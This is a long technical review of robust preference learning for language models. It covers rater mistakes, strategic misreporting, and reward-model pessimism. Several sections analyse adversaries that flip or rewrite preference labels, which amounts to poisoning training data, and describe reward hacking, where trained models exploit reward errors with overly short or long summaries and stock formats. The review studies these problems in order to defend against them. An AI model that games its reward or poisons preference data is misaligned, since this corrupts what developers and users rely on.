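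If a developer drops 10% of the records on the example pair before applying KLDPO, all of them labels for B, the share for A rises to 0.76/0.90, or 0.84. KLDPO at τ = 1 then gives 0.70, compared with 0.64 if no records are dropped. Dropping 16% brings the result back to 0.76, the same as ordinary training. The two assumptions about raters can therefore cancel out, and the developer can't tell from the labels how much to drop.

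*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) limits the adversary to simple functions of the model's internal features and the label, such as a linear function with small coefficients. It does this because a neglected group often shares a simple feature, while randomly mislabelled records have little in common apart from a high loss. The adversary can raise the weight of all photographs with a certain background, but it can't pick out individual records just because their loss is high.

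On CelebA without added noise, accuracy for the worst-off group was 46.9% with ordinary training, 64.7% with unrestricted DRO, 80.9% with one version of the restricted method, and 88.4% with group DRO, which requires group tags. With random label noise added, the restricted method still clearly outperformed methods that raise the weight of any high-loss record, and it was better at finding records from the true minority.

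Later work on preference data mostly did not take up this idea. Dr. DPO, R3M and Hölder-DPO all treat a record according to how well the model predicts its label, not whether similar records are surprising in the same way. Applying the idea to preferences would require care, because a group's shared feature may be a trait of the raters that does not appear in the text. Many mistakes also have simple features. In the earlier example with 9,200 records, the 200 dissenting labels form an obvious pattern whether they came from a neglected group or from swapped buttons.

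### When mistakes follow a pattern

A systematic mistake that changes the labels only slightly can still distort the learned reward substantially. Suppose that raters' attraction to length adds 0.5 to the reward gap in favour of the longer answer, and that the developer assumes the standard Bradley–Terry model. On pairs of equal quality, 62% of labels then favour the longer answer instead of 50%. The KL divergence between these two label distributions is only 0.03 nats, but the learned reward gap is wrong by 0.5 on every such pair, however many labels the developer collects. The learned reward also reverses the order of any pair in which the shorter answer is better by less than 0.5.

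In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how far errors in the assumed human model can distort rewards inferred from people's actions instead of their comparisons. They first showed that for any continuous set of actions and any dataset, there is a human whose behaviour differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This human departs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset, as if they knew in advance which ones the developer would record. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

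Their second result is more reassuring. If the log-probability of each action is sufficiently curved as a function of the reward parameters, the expected squared error in those parameters is at most

(2/c) × the average KL divergence between the real and assumed human,

where c is the minimum curvature. In the length example, with true gaps between 0 and 0.5, this bound is about 0.31 and the actual squared error is 0.25. For Bradley–Terry choices the curvature is s(1 − s), which falls from 0.25 at an even split to 0.01 at 99% support, so the guarantee is weakest on pairs where raters nearly all agree.

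Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players often failed to account for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. As the researchers made their assumed model of the players more accurate, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. This supports modeling mistakes more accurately, but the evidence comes from one simple task and a reward with a single unknown number.

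*Human irrationality* (2021) found that, in simulated decision problems, treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy led to very poor estimates of the reward. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often gave much better estimates. If the same holds for comparisons, a developer should worry more about whether the mistakes are random flips at all than about whether the flip rate is 0.10 or 0.15.

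### Telling a mistaken rater from a neglected one

To find out whether mistakes are random, a developer can ask the dissenters again. On the example pair, suppose that everyone prefers A and slips 24% of the time. Of the raters who chose B, only 24% would choose it again. If the population consists of groups M and N, the figure is

(0.08 × 0.1 + 0.16 × 0.8) / 0.24 ≈ 57%,

because one third of the labels for B come from group M and two thirds from group N. With 50 such raters, we would expect about 12 to repeat the choice in the first case and 28 in the second. This is a sharper test than asking everyone again, where the match rates were 64% and 79%, and it needs far fewer labels.

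Raters who misunderstand the task also repeat their choices, so the developer needs evidence beyond the labels to find them. If B contains a factual error, the developer can point it out and ask for a new choice. A rater who missed the error should switch to A, but one who wanted B for its brevity may not. The developer can similarly explain what "helpful" means in the instructions, but this also teaches raters the developer's own view, and some may switch just to comply.

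Rater identities add a third kind of evidence. If the people who choose B here also choose short answers elsewhere, a shared preference is more likely than a series of accidents. A length bias would produce the same pattern, so the developer still has to decide whether these users want brevity or are being distracted by it from quality. Robust DPO, symmetric losses and the outlier methods all preempt that decision by treating the less common answer as the mistaken one.

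## What do defences against hostile raters assume?

Repeating questions can expose accidental errors but not deliberate falsehoods. Defences against deliberate falsehoods rest on assumptions about what hostile people can do and what they want. Some assume an attacker who may alter a bounded share of the records for any reason. Others assume a strategic rater, who has a sincere preference about the final model and misreports when that brings the model closer to it. A developer would like to delete an attacker's labels, but a strategic rater is one of the people the model should serve, and would answer honestly if that were in their interest.

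### A bounded share of altered records

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can inspect the whole dataset and then rewrite up to a share ε of the records, both answers and labels. The paper calls this Huber contamination, although that name usually refers to a weaker attacker who can't look at the data first. The learner doesn't know which records have changed but must know ε.

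The defence fits the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which searches for the reward function and the subset of (1 − ε)N records that together make the labels most probable. It alternates between fitting the reward to the records it has kept and keeping the records whose labels are most probable under that reward. The method is therefore optimistic about which labels are honest, but it is pessimistic about the reward because the model then trains against the worst reward function that remains plausible.

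The guarantee depends on coverage, which is how widely the compared answers vary in the features that determine the reward. If the answers vary enough in every direction, the bound on the reward lost to contamination is almost proportional to ε. Under weaker conditions, which roughly require the data to cover what a good model would do, the bound is proportional to √ε or ε^(1/4). Cutting ε from 4% to 1% divides these three bounds by about 4, 2 and 1.4.

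The strongest guarantee requires a coverage coefficient of at least 5ε, which is very hard to meet for a model with many features. Suppose each answer has a feature vector with d entries and length at most 1. The squared distance between two answers is then at most 4. That total is split across d directions, so the coefficient cannot exceed 4/d, and the contamination rate ε cannot exceed 0.8/d. This allows about 5% contamination with 15 features, but only 0.02%, or two records in 10,000, with 4,000. The limit shrinks as features are added because an attacker with few records overall may still control most of those that bear on a rare feature.

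*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to n agents that act together, such as self-driving cars, each with its own reward. The attacker again sees everything and may alter a share ε of the records, where ε is below one half. Each record holds one label per agent, so a single altered record can contain n false labels. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The distance from equilibrium grows roughly as nε when the data cover every direction, and as n√ε when they cover only an equilibrium and departures from it by one agent at a time. Nobody has shown whether √ε is the best possible rate under the second, weaker condition.

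### Counting flips

Other work limits the number of flipped labels. In Ni and Lai's *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the adversary sees each honest label as it arrives and may flip at most C of them over K comparisons. The learner sees only the resulting labels and an upper bound on C. Ni and Lai judge a model by its average result in the worst share α of outcomes. Up to constants and smaller terms, its total regret is at most

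(d/κ) · √(K/α) + (d/κ) · C/α,

where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. The first term is the cost of learning from honest but noisy labels, and the second is the cost of the flips. With 10,000 comparisons and α = 1, which means the ordinary average, the terms are equal at 100 flips. At α = 0.1 they are equal at 32. A developer who cares only about the worst tenth of outcomes therefore has a guarantee that is ten times as sensitive to each hostile label.

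Ni and Lai's algorithm gives less weight to comparisons with unusual features. It sets the weight before the label arrives, so the weight can't depend on which answer the rater chose. But questions that only a small group asks may well have unusual features, and so get less weight.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, also choose weights without looking at labels. They score each record by how far a flip would move the training gradient, which in their simplified version of DPO is β times the distance between the two answers' features. Trim-K removes the K records with the highest scores, where K is the assumed maximum number of flips, and a softer version reduces their weight instead. The guarantee no longer holds if K is too low, but a developer who sets it too high throws away more honest data.

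The error bound for Trim-K adds the bias from removing honest records to the effect of any flips that remain. In ordinary DPO, K flips can move the average gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. The version of the Trim-K bound that can be calculated from the scores is never lower than this, because it contains the same quantity plus two more terms. Trimming helps only if the remaining records can adequately represent the ones it removes.

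Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, flipping 30% of the labels. They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are. When the flips fell on the highest-scoring records, Trim-K cut the divergence from a model trained on clean data from 0.155 to 0.018. Against flips chosen to steer the model towards a particular target, a version of Trim-K with an added penalty reached 0.118, compared with 0.130 for DPO with the same penalty. At budgets below 20%, the defence could do more damage than the attack.

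| Work | What the adversary may do | What the learner must know | How the guarantee worsens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | See all the data, then rewrite a share ε of records | ε | Roughly as ε, √ε or ε^(1/4), depending on coverage |
| Nika and colleagues | The same, with n labels per record | ε | Roughly as nε or n√ε |
| Ni and Lai | See each label, then flip up to C | An upper bound on C | In proportion to C/α |
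| Yang and colleagues | Flip up to K of N labels | An upper bound on K | Roughly as K/N |

### When the budget is as large as a minority

Suppose a developer believes an attacker may have flipped up to 20% of the labels on the example pair. The recorded share for A is 0.76, so the honest share could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.96. Group N's labels for B make up 16% of all labels. If the developer treats them all as flips, the honest share becomes 0.92, which is within that range. A budget of 20% therefore lets the developer mistake a sincere minority for an attack.

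What happens to group N then depends on the method:

| Method with a 20% budget | Learned probability s |
|---|---|
| Training against the worst case in the range | 0.56 |
| Trim-K | 0.76 |
| Trimmed maximum likelihood | 0.95 |

All records of the same pair have the same score, so Trim-K removes labels for A and B alike and makes no difference. Trimmed maximum likelihood removes 20 of every 24 labels for B, so its estimate favours A more strongly than group M does.

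The labels on this pair can't show which result is right. Choosing the middle of the range, 0.76, keeps the largest possible error as small as it can be, and ordinary training already gives that value. The error could still be 0.20, so no defence can guarantee an error smaller than ε on a single pair. Trimming can do better only when labels on related pairs show which records don't fit. But if group N has unusual tastes throughout the dataset, its records won't fit either, and since the group supplies 20% of the dataset, the budget is large enough to remove all of them. A budget of 5% does much less harm, since trimmed maximum likelihood then gives 0.80.

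### Why honest answers may not pay

To misreport to their advantage, raters need some idea of the rule the developer uses to combine labels and a reason to care about the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as strategic agents once they understand the rule. A crowd worker who supplies a few dozen of many thousands of comparisons has little to gain, but a small expert panel or an organised group might have more.

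Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. They use a small example to show that existing methods are not strategyproof. Suppose one rater values only detail and another only warmth. Answer X has 0.5 units of each, and answer Y has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. The total reward is 1 for X and 0.75 for Y, so a method that maximises the total picks X, and the first rater gets 0.5. If that rater claims to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, their reported reward for X falls to 0. The total for X drops to 0.5, below Y's 0.75, so the method picks Y and the first rater gets 0.75.

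In a second example, one strategic rater reduces the average reward from almost the maximum to almost zero. The result depends on the other raters having weak preferences. With k raters in all, each of the others has preferences only 1/(k − 1) as strong as the method allows a rater to claim.

Raters who only choose between answers can't state how strongly they feel, but the Bradley–Terry model treats more consistent choices as a stronger preference. Raters can therefore exaggerate by always choosing the answer they lean towards. If group N did this on the example pair, the recorded share for A would fall from 0.76 to 0.72. If group M did it too, the share would be 0.80. The effect is small because each label counts once. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that ordinary training on pooled labels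 becomes strategyproof in the limit where everyone always picks their preferred answer, provided that questions have the same distribution in training and in use. In that limit, the labels no longer show how strongly anyone feels.

### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average reward. For example, 100 raters might each have a different favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, while a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everyone. The compromise then has an average reward of 0.99, and each favourite about 0.01. But a classic voting theorem implies that a strategyproof rule must follow one rater, choose between two answers fixed in advance, or pick at random among rules of these kinds, so it will rarely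 choose the compromise.

With only two answers, strategyproof rules are easy to find, but they can treat a minority very differently. On the example pair, a majority vote gives s = 1. The random-rater rule, which uses the answer of one rater chosen at random, gives s = 0.80 if each person always picks the answer they lean towards. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that both rules remain strategyproof when the developer applies them question by question. Neither rule depends on how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the random-rater rule can cause an unlimited loss in welfare if a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose.

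They found only a limited loss in real choices about kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot answers. This is reassuring, but they inferred how strong people's preferences were from the choices, so a person who felt strongly but answered inconsistently would have seemed indifferent.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes another option, which is to pay raters for informative answers when nobody can check the truth. The simplest scheme, paying people to match another rater, would work badly here. On the example pair, choosing A matches a random rater 76% of the time, so even members of group N would earn more by choosing A.

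### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a median to combine raters' rewards, to avoid the worst of this loss without payments. Their algorithm estimates how much each rater values each feature, with a margin of error. For every combination of values within those margins, it takes the median across raters, one feature at a time. It then picks the model whose worst-case reward over those medians is highest.

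A median limits the effect of exaggeration because a rater who is already above it cannot raise it by claiming more. If five raters value a feature at −1, 0, 1, 2 and 6, the mean is 1.6 and the median is 1. If the last rater claims 60 instead, the mean rises to 12.4 and the median stays at 1.

The algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can still let a rater gain by misreporting. The possible gain shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per rater. The proof also assumes that the developer can adjust every feature independently. That is doubtful for text, where adding detail usually makes an answer longer. Without this assumption, a rater might misreport on one feature to gain on another.

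The bound on lost reward includes a term that grows as k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of labels from each. A developer who doubles the number of raters therefore needs four times as many labels from each to keep this term the same size. Community Alignment has 3,196 raters and about 73 comparisons from each, so k/√n is about 374, which is almost certainly too large for the bound to be useful.

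Using the median can also discard a minority's preferences. Suppose A and B differ in one feature. Group M's reward gap is 2.20 and group N's is −1.39, so the mean is 1.48 but the median is 2.20. The median gives s = 0.90, which is exactly group M's preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that their algorithm approaches the model with the highest average reward as raters and labels increase. Their proof relies on the median approaching the mean, which holds for symmetric distributions but not for lopsided ones. If group N's gap were −10, the mean would be −0.24, in favour of B, but the median would stay at 2.20 however many raters the developer hired.

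### Does protecting the worst-off reward complaint?

A method that gives priority to the worst-off rater may give raters a reason to seem worse off than they are. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this for a method that maximises the lowest reward of any rater. Take answers X and Y again, with one rater who values only detail and another who values detail and warmth equally, at half a point per unit of each. X gives each rater 0.5, while Y gives them 0.75 and 0.375, so the method picks X. If the first rater claims to dislike warmth, their reported reward for X falls to 0, and the method switches to Y. The second rater can retaliate by claiming to dislike detail. The method then picks X again, as it would if both raters were honest, even though both reports are false.

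Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that guaranteeing every rater a minimum level of welfare has the same effect as giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it, so raters can gain influence by looking dissatisfied. When they applied such minimums to preferences from 2,387 Community Alignment raters, most of the loss in average welfare came from a small number of people. Some of them may have had unusual values, but the minimum would also protect a preference fitted to a rater's random clicks.

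Group DRO creates a different incentive because it weights groups by how badly the model predicts their labels. On the example pair, the higher of the two groups' losses is smallest at s = 0.5 whether group N chooses B 80% of the time or always, so the group gains nothing by exaggerating on that pair. But suppose there is a second, equally common pair on which 95% of both groups agree, and the model has separate parameters for each pair. If group N's labels on the second pair were split evenly instead, its average loss would rise, the adversary would give it more weight, and the probability for A on the disputed pair would fall from 0.50 to 0.41. Group N would lose out on the second pair, where the model's probability for the group's preferred answer would fall from 0.95 to 0.64. Group DRO can therefore give more weight to a group for being hard to predict, whether the group is strategic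 or just careless.

### Near-duplicate answers

One defence assumes nothing about motive. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) examines what happens when a dataset contains several nearly identical answers. Someone may have added them to influence the model, or a language model may have repeated itself.

Duplicate answers can change the average win rates that Bradley–Terry training uses to rank answers. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C. A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 57.5%, so A ranks first. If the dataset gains a near-copy of C and no rater's preferences change, A's average stays at 60% but B's rises to 63%, so B ranks first.

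Procaccia and colleagues fix this by weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. C and its copy then split roughly the weight C had alone, so A stays ahead. They tested the method on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After they added near-copies, ordinary training switched from rewarding romance most to rewarding art most, while the weighted version hardly changed. They do not estimate how common near-copies are in real datasets.

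The method assumes that raters value similar answers similarly, so, like a Wasserstein set, it depends on a good measure of similarity. It gives more weight to unusual answers, but not to unusual raters. When A and B are the only answers, the weights don't change the balance of labels, so group N gains no influence. The method could help unusual raters indirectly where language models write many answers that express the same values, because a rare answer that expresses different values would get more weight.

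## What does pessimism about the reward assume about raters?

Even if every rater is honest and careful, a reward model will be wrong about many answers, because raters can judge only a tiny share of what a language model might write. Pessimism guards against this by scoring an answer near the low end of its plausible rewards. The ambiguity set now contains reward functions instead of distributions of records, and the basic objective is

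max over models π of [ min over r in R of the average reward r for π's answers ],

where R contains the reward functions that explain the raters' labels reasonably well.

### Why training exploits overestimates

Suppose a model can give 16 equally good answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores each with an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The highest score will be 0.88 too high on average. Training towards high scores therefore favours answers that the reward model scores too highly, which is called reward hacking or overoptimisation.

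The KL penalty limits the damage, but a weak penalty magnifies errors. In the formula for the best penalised model, overrating an answer by 0.5 multiplies its odds by 1.6 when the penalty weight β is 1 and by 148 when β is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss from training on an imperfect reward can grow exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β.

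Ordinary accuracy tests can miss these errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a set of 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, varying only the random seeds within a set. Within each set, the models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. But on two of the tasks, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 new answers was best.

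### An adversary that has to fit the labels

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, let an adversary choose the reward function but make it pay for contradicting the raters. Their objective is

max over π, min over r of { η · [reward of π − reward of a baseline − β · KL(π, π₀)] + loss of r on the labels }.

The adversary tries to make π score badly, but a reward function that fits the labels poorly raises the last term. The weight η therefore acts as a radius, since a larger η leads the adversary to depart further from the labels. If there were no baseline, the adversary could lower every reward by the same amount without raising the last term.

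Under some technical conditions, the whole game reduces to a loss that is easy to compute:

DPO loss + ηβ · average of −log π(y⁺|x).

The second term rewards the model for imitating the answers that raters preferred. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with three answers, a, b and c, and a single label favouring a over b. The worst answer is c, which was never compared with the others. DPO's loss is minimised once b has probability zero, however the rest is split between a and c. The imitation term moves all the probability to a.

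The term matters much less where raters have compared the answers and disagree. On the example pair, if A and B are the only possible answers, the learned probability is

s = 0.76 − η · [π(A) − 0.76].

Liu and colleagues used η = 0.005. With β = 0.1, the finished model writes A almost every time, so s falls only from 0.76 to 0.759. This adversary targets answers for which there is little evidence in the data, but the data contain plenty of evidence that group N disagrees with group M.

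In tests on two 7-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers over DPO's in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. With 150 examples per model, the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly better than chance. Scores on two chat benchmarks also rose, mostly by small amounts.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the reward model itself. Its method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts from an ordinary reward model. At each step, the algorithm generates a batch of answers to a prompt (64, for example) and picks the one with the highest current reward. It then lowers that answer's reward relative to a reference answer, while a second term keeps the reward model's predictions close to the raters' labels. The algorithm tends to pick overrated answers, so their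 rewards fall the most.

Xu, Kang and colleagues drop the KL penalty because they consider it unnecessary once the reward is pessimistic. The table shows how often a language model preferred their models' summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones.

| Reward used in training | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% | 40.8% |

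PET prevented a collapse, but its best result was only 0.6 points above ordinary training with a KL penalty, so on this task it mainly replaced the KL penalty as a safeguard. In the same tests, Liu and colleagues' method scored 34.0%, below DPO's 38.8%.

A third method builds an explicit confidence region. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure the uncertainty of an answer's reward by

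b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where e is the reward model's internal representation of the prompt and answer, and M sums up the representations of all the answers that raters compared. The uncertainty is small for an answer that resembles many of those and large for an unfamiliar one. M contains no labels, and b is the same for every answer. Two equally familiar answers therefore get the same uncertainty, even if raters were unanimous about one and evenly split over the other.

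Their adversary must pick one reward function for all the model's answers, whereas separate penalties allow a different worst case for each answer. This makes their method less pessimistic, for the same reason that a shared limit on label errors is less pessimistic than a separate limit for each pair.

### Ensembles and the formula behind them

A developer can also estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) proposes two pessimistic ways to combine their scores: taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. In the experiments, neither rule led to overoptimisation when used to select the best of many answers, even with 25% label noise. Using the plain mean did at that noise level.

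Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They found that ensembles helped, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs, but that taking the minimum worked worse than the other rules. Ensembles also failed to prevent some kinds of reward hacking, because every member had the same weakness and there was no disagreement to penalise. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock formats.

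Different data may explain part of the contrast. Coste and colleagues got their labels from a "gold" reward model, so their experiments had one true reward by design. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for dialogue and summary quality, and any bias that raters share goes into every member of the ensemble. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging more reward models approaches the ideal result if their errors are unbiased, but that reward hacking persists if the models share errors.

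In June 2026, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the rules for combining scores are versions of one formula. Let p be a distribution over an answer's possible rewards. An adversary replaces p with another distribution and pays β times the KL divergence between them. The resulting worst-case reward is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

This is the same exponential reweighting as in KLDPO, applied to possible rewards instead of records. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. If p is a normal distribution, the formula is exactly the mean minus variance/(2β).

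Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and two score it −1. If these ten scores are the whole distribution, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| β | Exact worst-case reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.6 |
| Approaching 0 | −1 | No lower limit |

At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a score far below every ensemble member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out this weakness but still recommend the rule as a default for small ensembles, which are too small to estimate the true shape of p. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

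They also derive an optimistic version from a Bayesian starting point. It has the same form with the signs reversed, so uncertainty raises an answer's reward instead of lowering it. Uncertainty alone therefore does not justify pessimism, because the developer also has to believe that overrating an answer is worse than underrating it.

### One true reward and too few labels

These methods share an assumption about raters. Liu and colleagues assume that a single true reward produced all the labels through the Bradley–Terry model, and that this reward is in the set the adversary can choose from. Xu, Kang and colleagues assume the same and blame reward hacking on the dataset's limited size. Zhang, Ton and colleagues intend their confidence region to contain "the ground-truth reward". Hahami and colleagues allow any distribution p, but say that its variance is useful only if it tracks the reward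 model's epistemic uncertainty.

If that assumption is right, more labels solve the problem. Liu and colleagues prove that their model's shortfall relative to any model the data cover well shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of labels, so four times as many labels halve the bound.

More labels do not help with a bias that raters share. In the earlier length example, the estimated gap between two equally good answers settles at 0.5 instead of zero. After about 70 labels, an interval of two standard errors around 0.5 no longer includes zero, so the ambiguity set excludes the true gap, which it would have contained with fewer labels.

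As with a shrinking KL radius, this pessimism disappears as the estimate of the pooled preference becomes precise, even though a fifth of the population still prefers B. It is also milder when raters are split, because the standard error of the estimated log-odds is smaller on divisive pairs. With 100 labels, the standard error is 0.23 if 76 favour A and 1.0 if 99 do.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses an ensemble to estimate the uncertainty from limited data, separately measures disagreement among several people's ratings, and discounts an action's score for both. But it treats the ratings as noisy samples of a single reward, so an answer that group N loves and group M dislikes can be discounted as much as one that group M loves and group N dislikes.

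Applying the unifying formula to people instead of possible truths causes a further problem, because comparisons do not determine where zero is on the reward scale. On the example pair, with group M's gap of 2.20, group N's gap of −1.39 and β = 1, the result depends on an arbitrary choice:

| Convention | Pessimistic gap in favour of A | Learned probability s |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's reward for B is 0 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
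| The two rewards add up to 0 | 1.32 | 0.79 |
| Everyone's reward for A is 0 | 1.98 | 0.88 |

The raters and their choices are identical in each row. Eisenstein and colleagues noticed the same difficulty with ensembles, where the minimum across members is meaningless if each member sets zero at a different point. They added a term that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. This makes the members comparable, but the zero point is a convention rather than something learned about raters.

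The size of the units is also arbitrary when a reward model estimates a mean and a variance for each answer. Suppose one answer has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 1 and no variance. If rewards follow a bell curve, raters choose the first answer 84% of the time. After subtracting half the variance, the first answer still scores higher, 1.5 to 1. Tripling every reward changes none of the raters' choices, but after the same subtraction the first answer scores lower, 1.5 to 3. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this kind of ambiguity by adding coarse ratings of answer quality to the comparisons.

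An ensemble can also represent people directly. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a collection of reward functions so that the share of functions favouring A matches the share of raters who favour it. On the example pair, 76% of the members would favour A, however many labels the developer collected. If the data does not identify raters, infinitely many mixtures of people fit the same shares, so the members need not correspond to real groups. A large variance in such an ensemble would mean that people disagree, and more data would not reduce it.

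### Two answers with the same win rate

Pessimism has a cost even when there is one true reward. Suppose raters compare answers X and Y with the same rival, and each wins 80% of the time. X has 1,000 ratings and Y has 10. The rival's reward is fixed at zero, so the reward of each answer is its log-odds of winning. With n ratings and a win rate of q, the standard error is

1/√(n · q(1 − q)).

| Answer | Wins | Estimated log-odds | Standard error | Two standard errors below |
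|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 800 of 1,000 | 1.39 | 0.08 | 1.23 |
| Y | 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 0.79 | −0.19 |

A pessimistic developer ranks Y below X, although raters liked the two equally often. The developer also ranks Y below the rival that it beat in eight of ten comparisons. If every win rate was equally likely in advance, there is a 97% chance that most people prefer Y to the rival. Even if Y had won nine of the ten, the pessimistic score would be only 0.09. After training with β = 0.1, the odds of X against Y would be about 1.5 million times as high as in the reference model.

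Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, build this kind of penalty into DPO. They treat answers as points in a network, with the number of comparisons as the strength of each link, and penalise an answer more if its links are weak. In the example, Y's penalty is about twice as large as those for X and the rival. In a grid-world simulation with uneven coverage, the method earned 6.9% more reward than DPO and broke 73% fewer constraints. Their language-model test used a different measure of uncertainty, based on the model's margin between two answers, and accuracy stayed at 58%.

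Answers that few people have judged are likely to be about topics that few people raise. The penalty for unfamiliar answers doesn't automatically put those topics at a disadvantage, because a model chooses between answers to the same prompt, and the penalties cancel if those answers are all equally unfamiliar.

Pessimism about the reward favours familiar answers over unfamiliar ones. If someone with diabetes asks how to fast safely during Ramadan, it favours advice to see a doctor, which resembles thousands of answers that raters have compared, over specific advice about meals and medication before dawn, which resembles very few. This happens even if the few raters who understood the question preferred the specific advice. Across many such questions, a small population would get more generic answers than everyone else.

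Caution also benefits that population, because with only ten ratings the reward model could easily have overrated a specific answer that is dangerous, and the people who asked would be harmed. Collecting more ratings would be better than choosing between these risks. If Y kept its 80% win rate over 100 comparisons, its pessimistic score would rise from −0.19 to 0.89, so 90 more ratings would remove most of the penalty. The developer could use the uncertainty estimates to decide where to collect them.

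Another option is to share information between groups. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that a method with a separate reward model for each group performed poorly when the worst-off group was a minority. Their alternative also learns from traits that the groups have in common, and it raised win rates by up to 20%. This helps a small group only to the extent that its preferences resemble other people's.

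Pessimism doesn't help a minority whose questions are common. In the earlier example about college applicants, well-off customers gave plenty of feedback on answers that mention Pell Grants, so the reward model can estimate those answers' low average reward precisely. The ambiguity set is therefore small, and the poorer students gain nothing from pessimism.

### Regret instead of reward

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) argues that pessimism about the reward itself is often excessive. Its method minimises the largest possible regret, the gap between the chosen model and the best model for the same reward function.

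The difference is easy to see with two answers. Suppose the learned reward gap in favour of A is 1.15 and the adversary can change the gap by up to δ. If a is the share of the time that the model writes A, its regret is (1 − a) times the gap when A is really better, and a times the size of the gap when B is. For δ above 1.15, the worst cases are therefore

(1 − a)(δ + 1.15) and a(δ − 1.15).

Setting them equal gives a = 1/2 + 1.15/(2δ). Standard DRO instead maximises the worst-case reward. Its adversary lowers the reward of whichever answer the model writes more often, so once δ exceeds 1.15 the optimal policy is to write each answer half the time.

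| Radius δ | A's share, minimising worst-case regret | A's share, maximising worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 88% | 50% |
| 2.3 | 75% | 50% |
| 4.6 | 63% | 50% |

These are shares of what the finished model writes, without a KL penalty, and can't be compared with the learned probability s. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret method earns at least as much true reward as standard DRO if the learned reward ranks the answers correctly. The ranking is wrong for group N, and at δ = 1.5 the regret method would give that group the answer it likes less 88% of the time instead of 50%.

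The practical version gives a bonus to sampled answers with a high reward but a low probability, and lets the radius grow as the model moves away from its starting point. Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model using one reward model and measured improvement with another, which they call "gold". They compared their method with alternatives including proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

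| Method | Peak gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| Regret optimisation, full version | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
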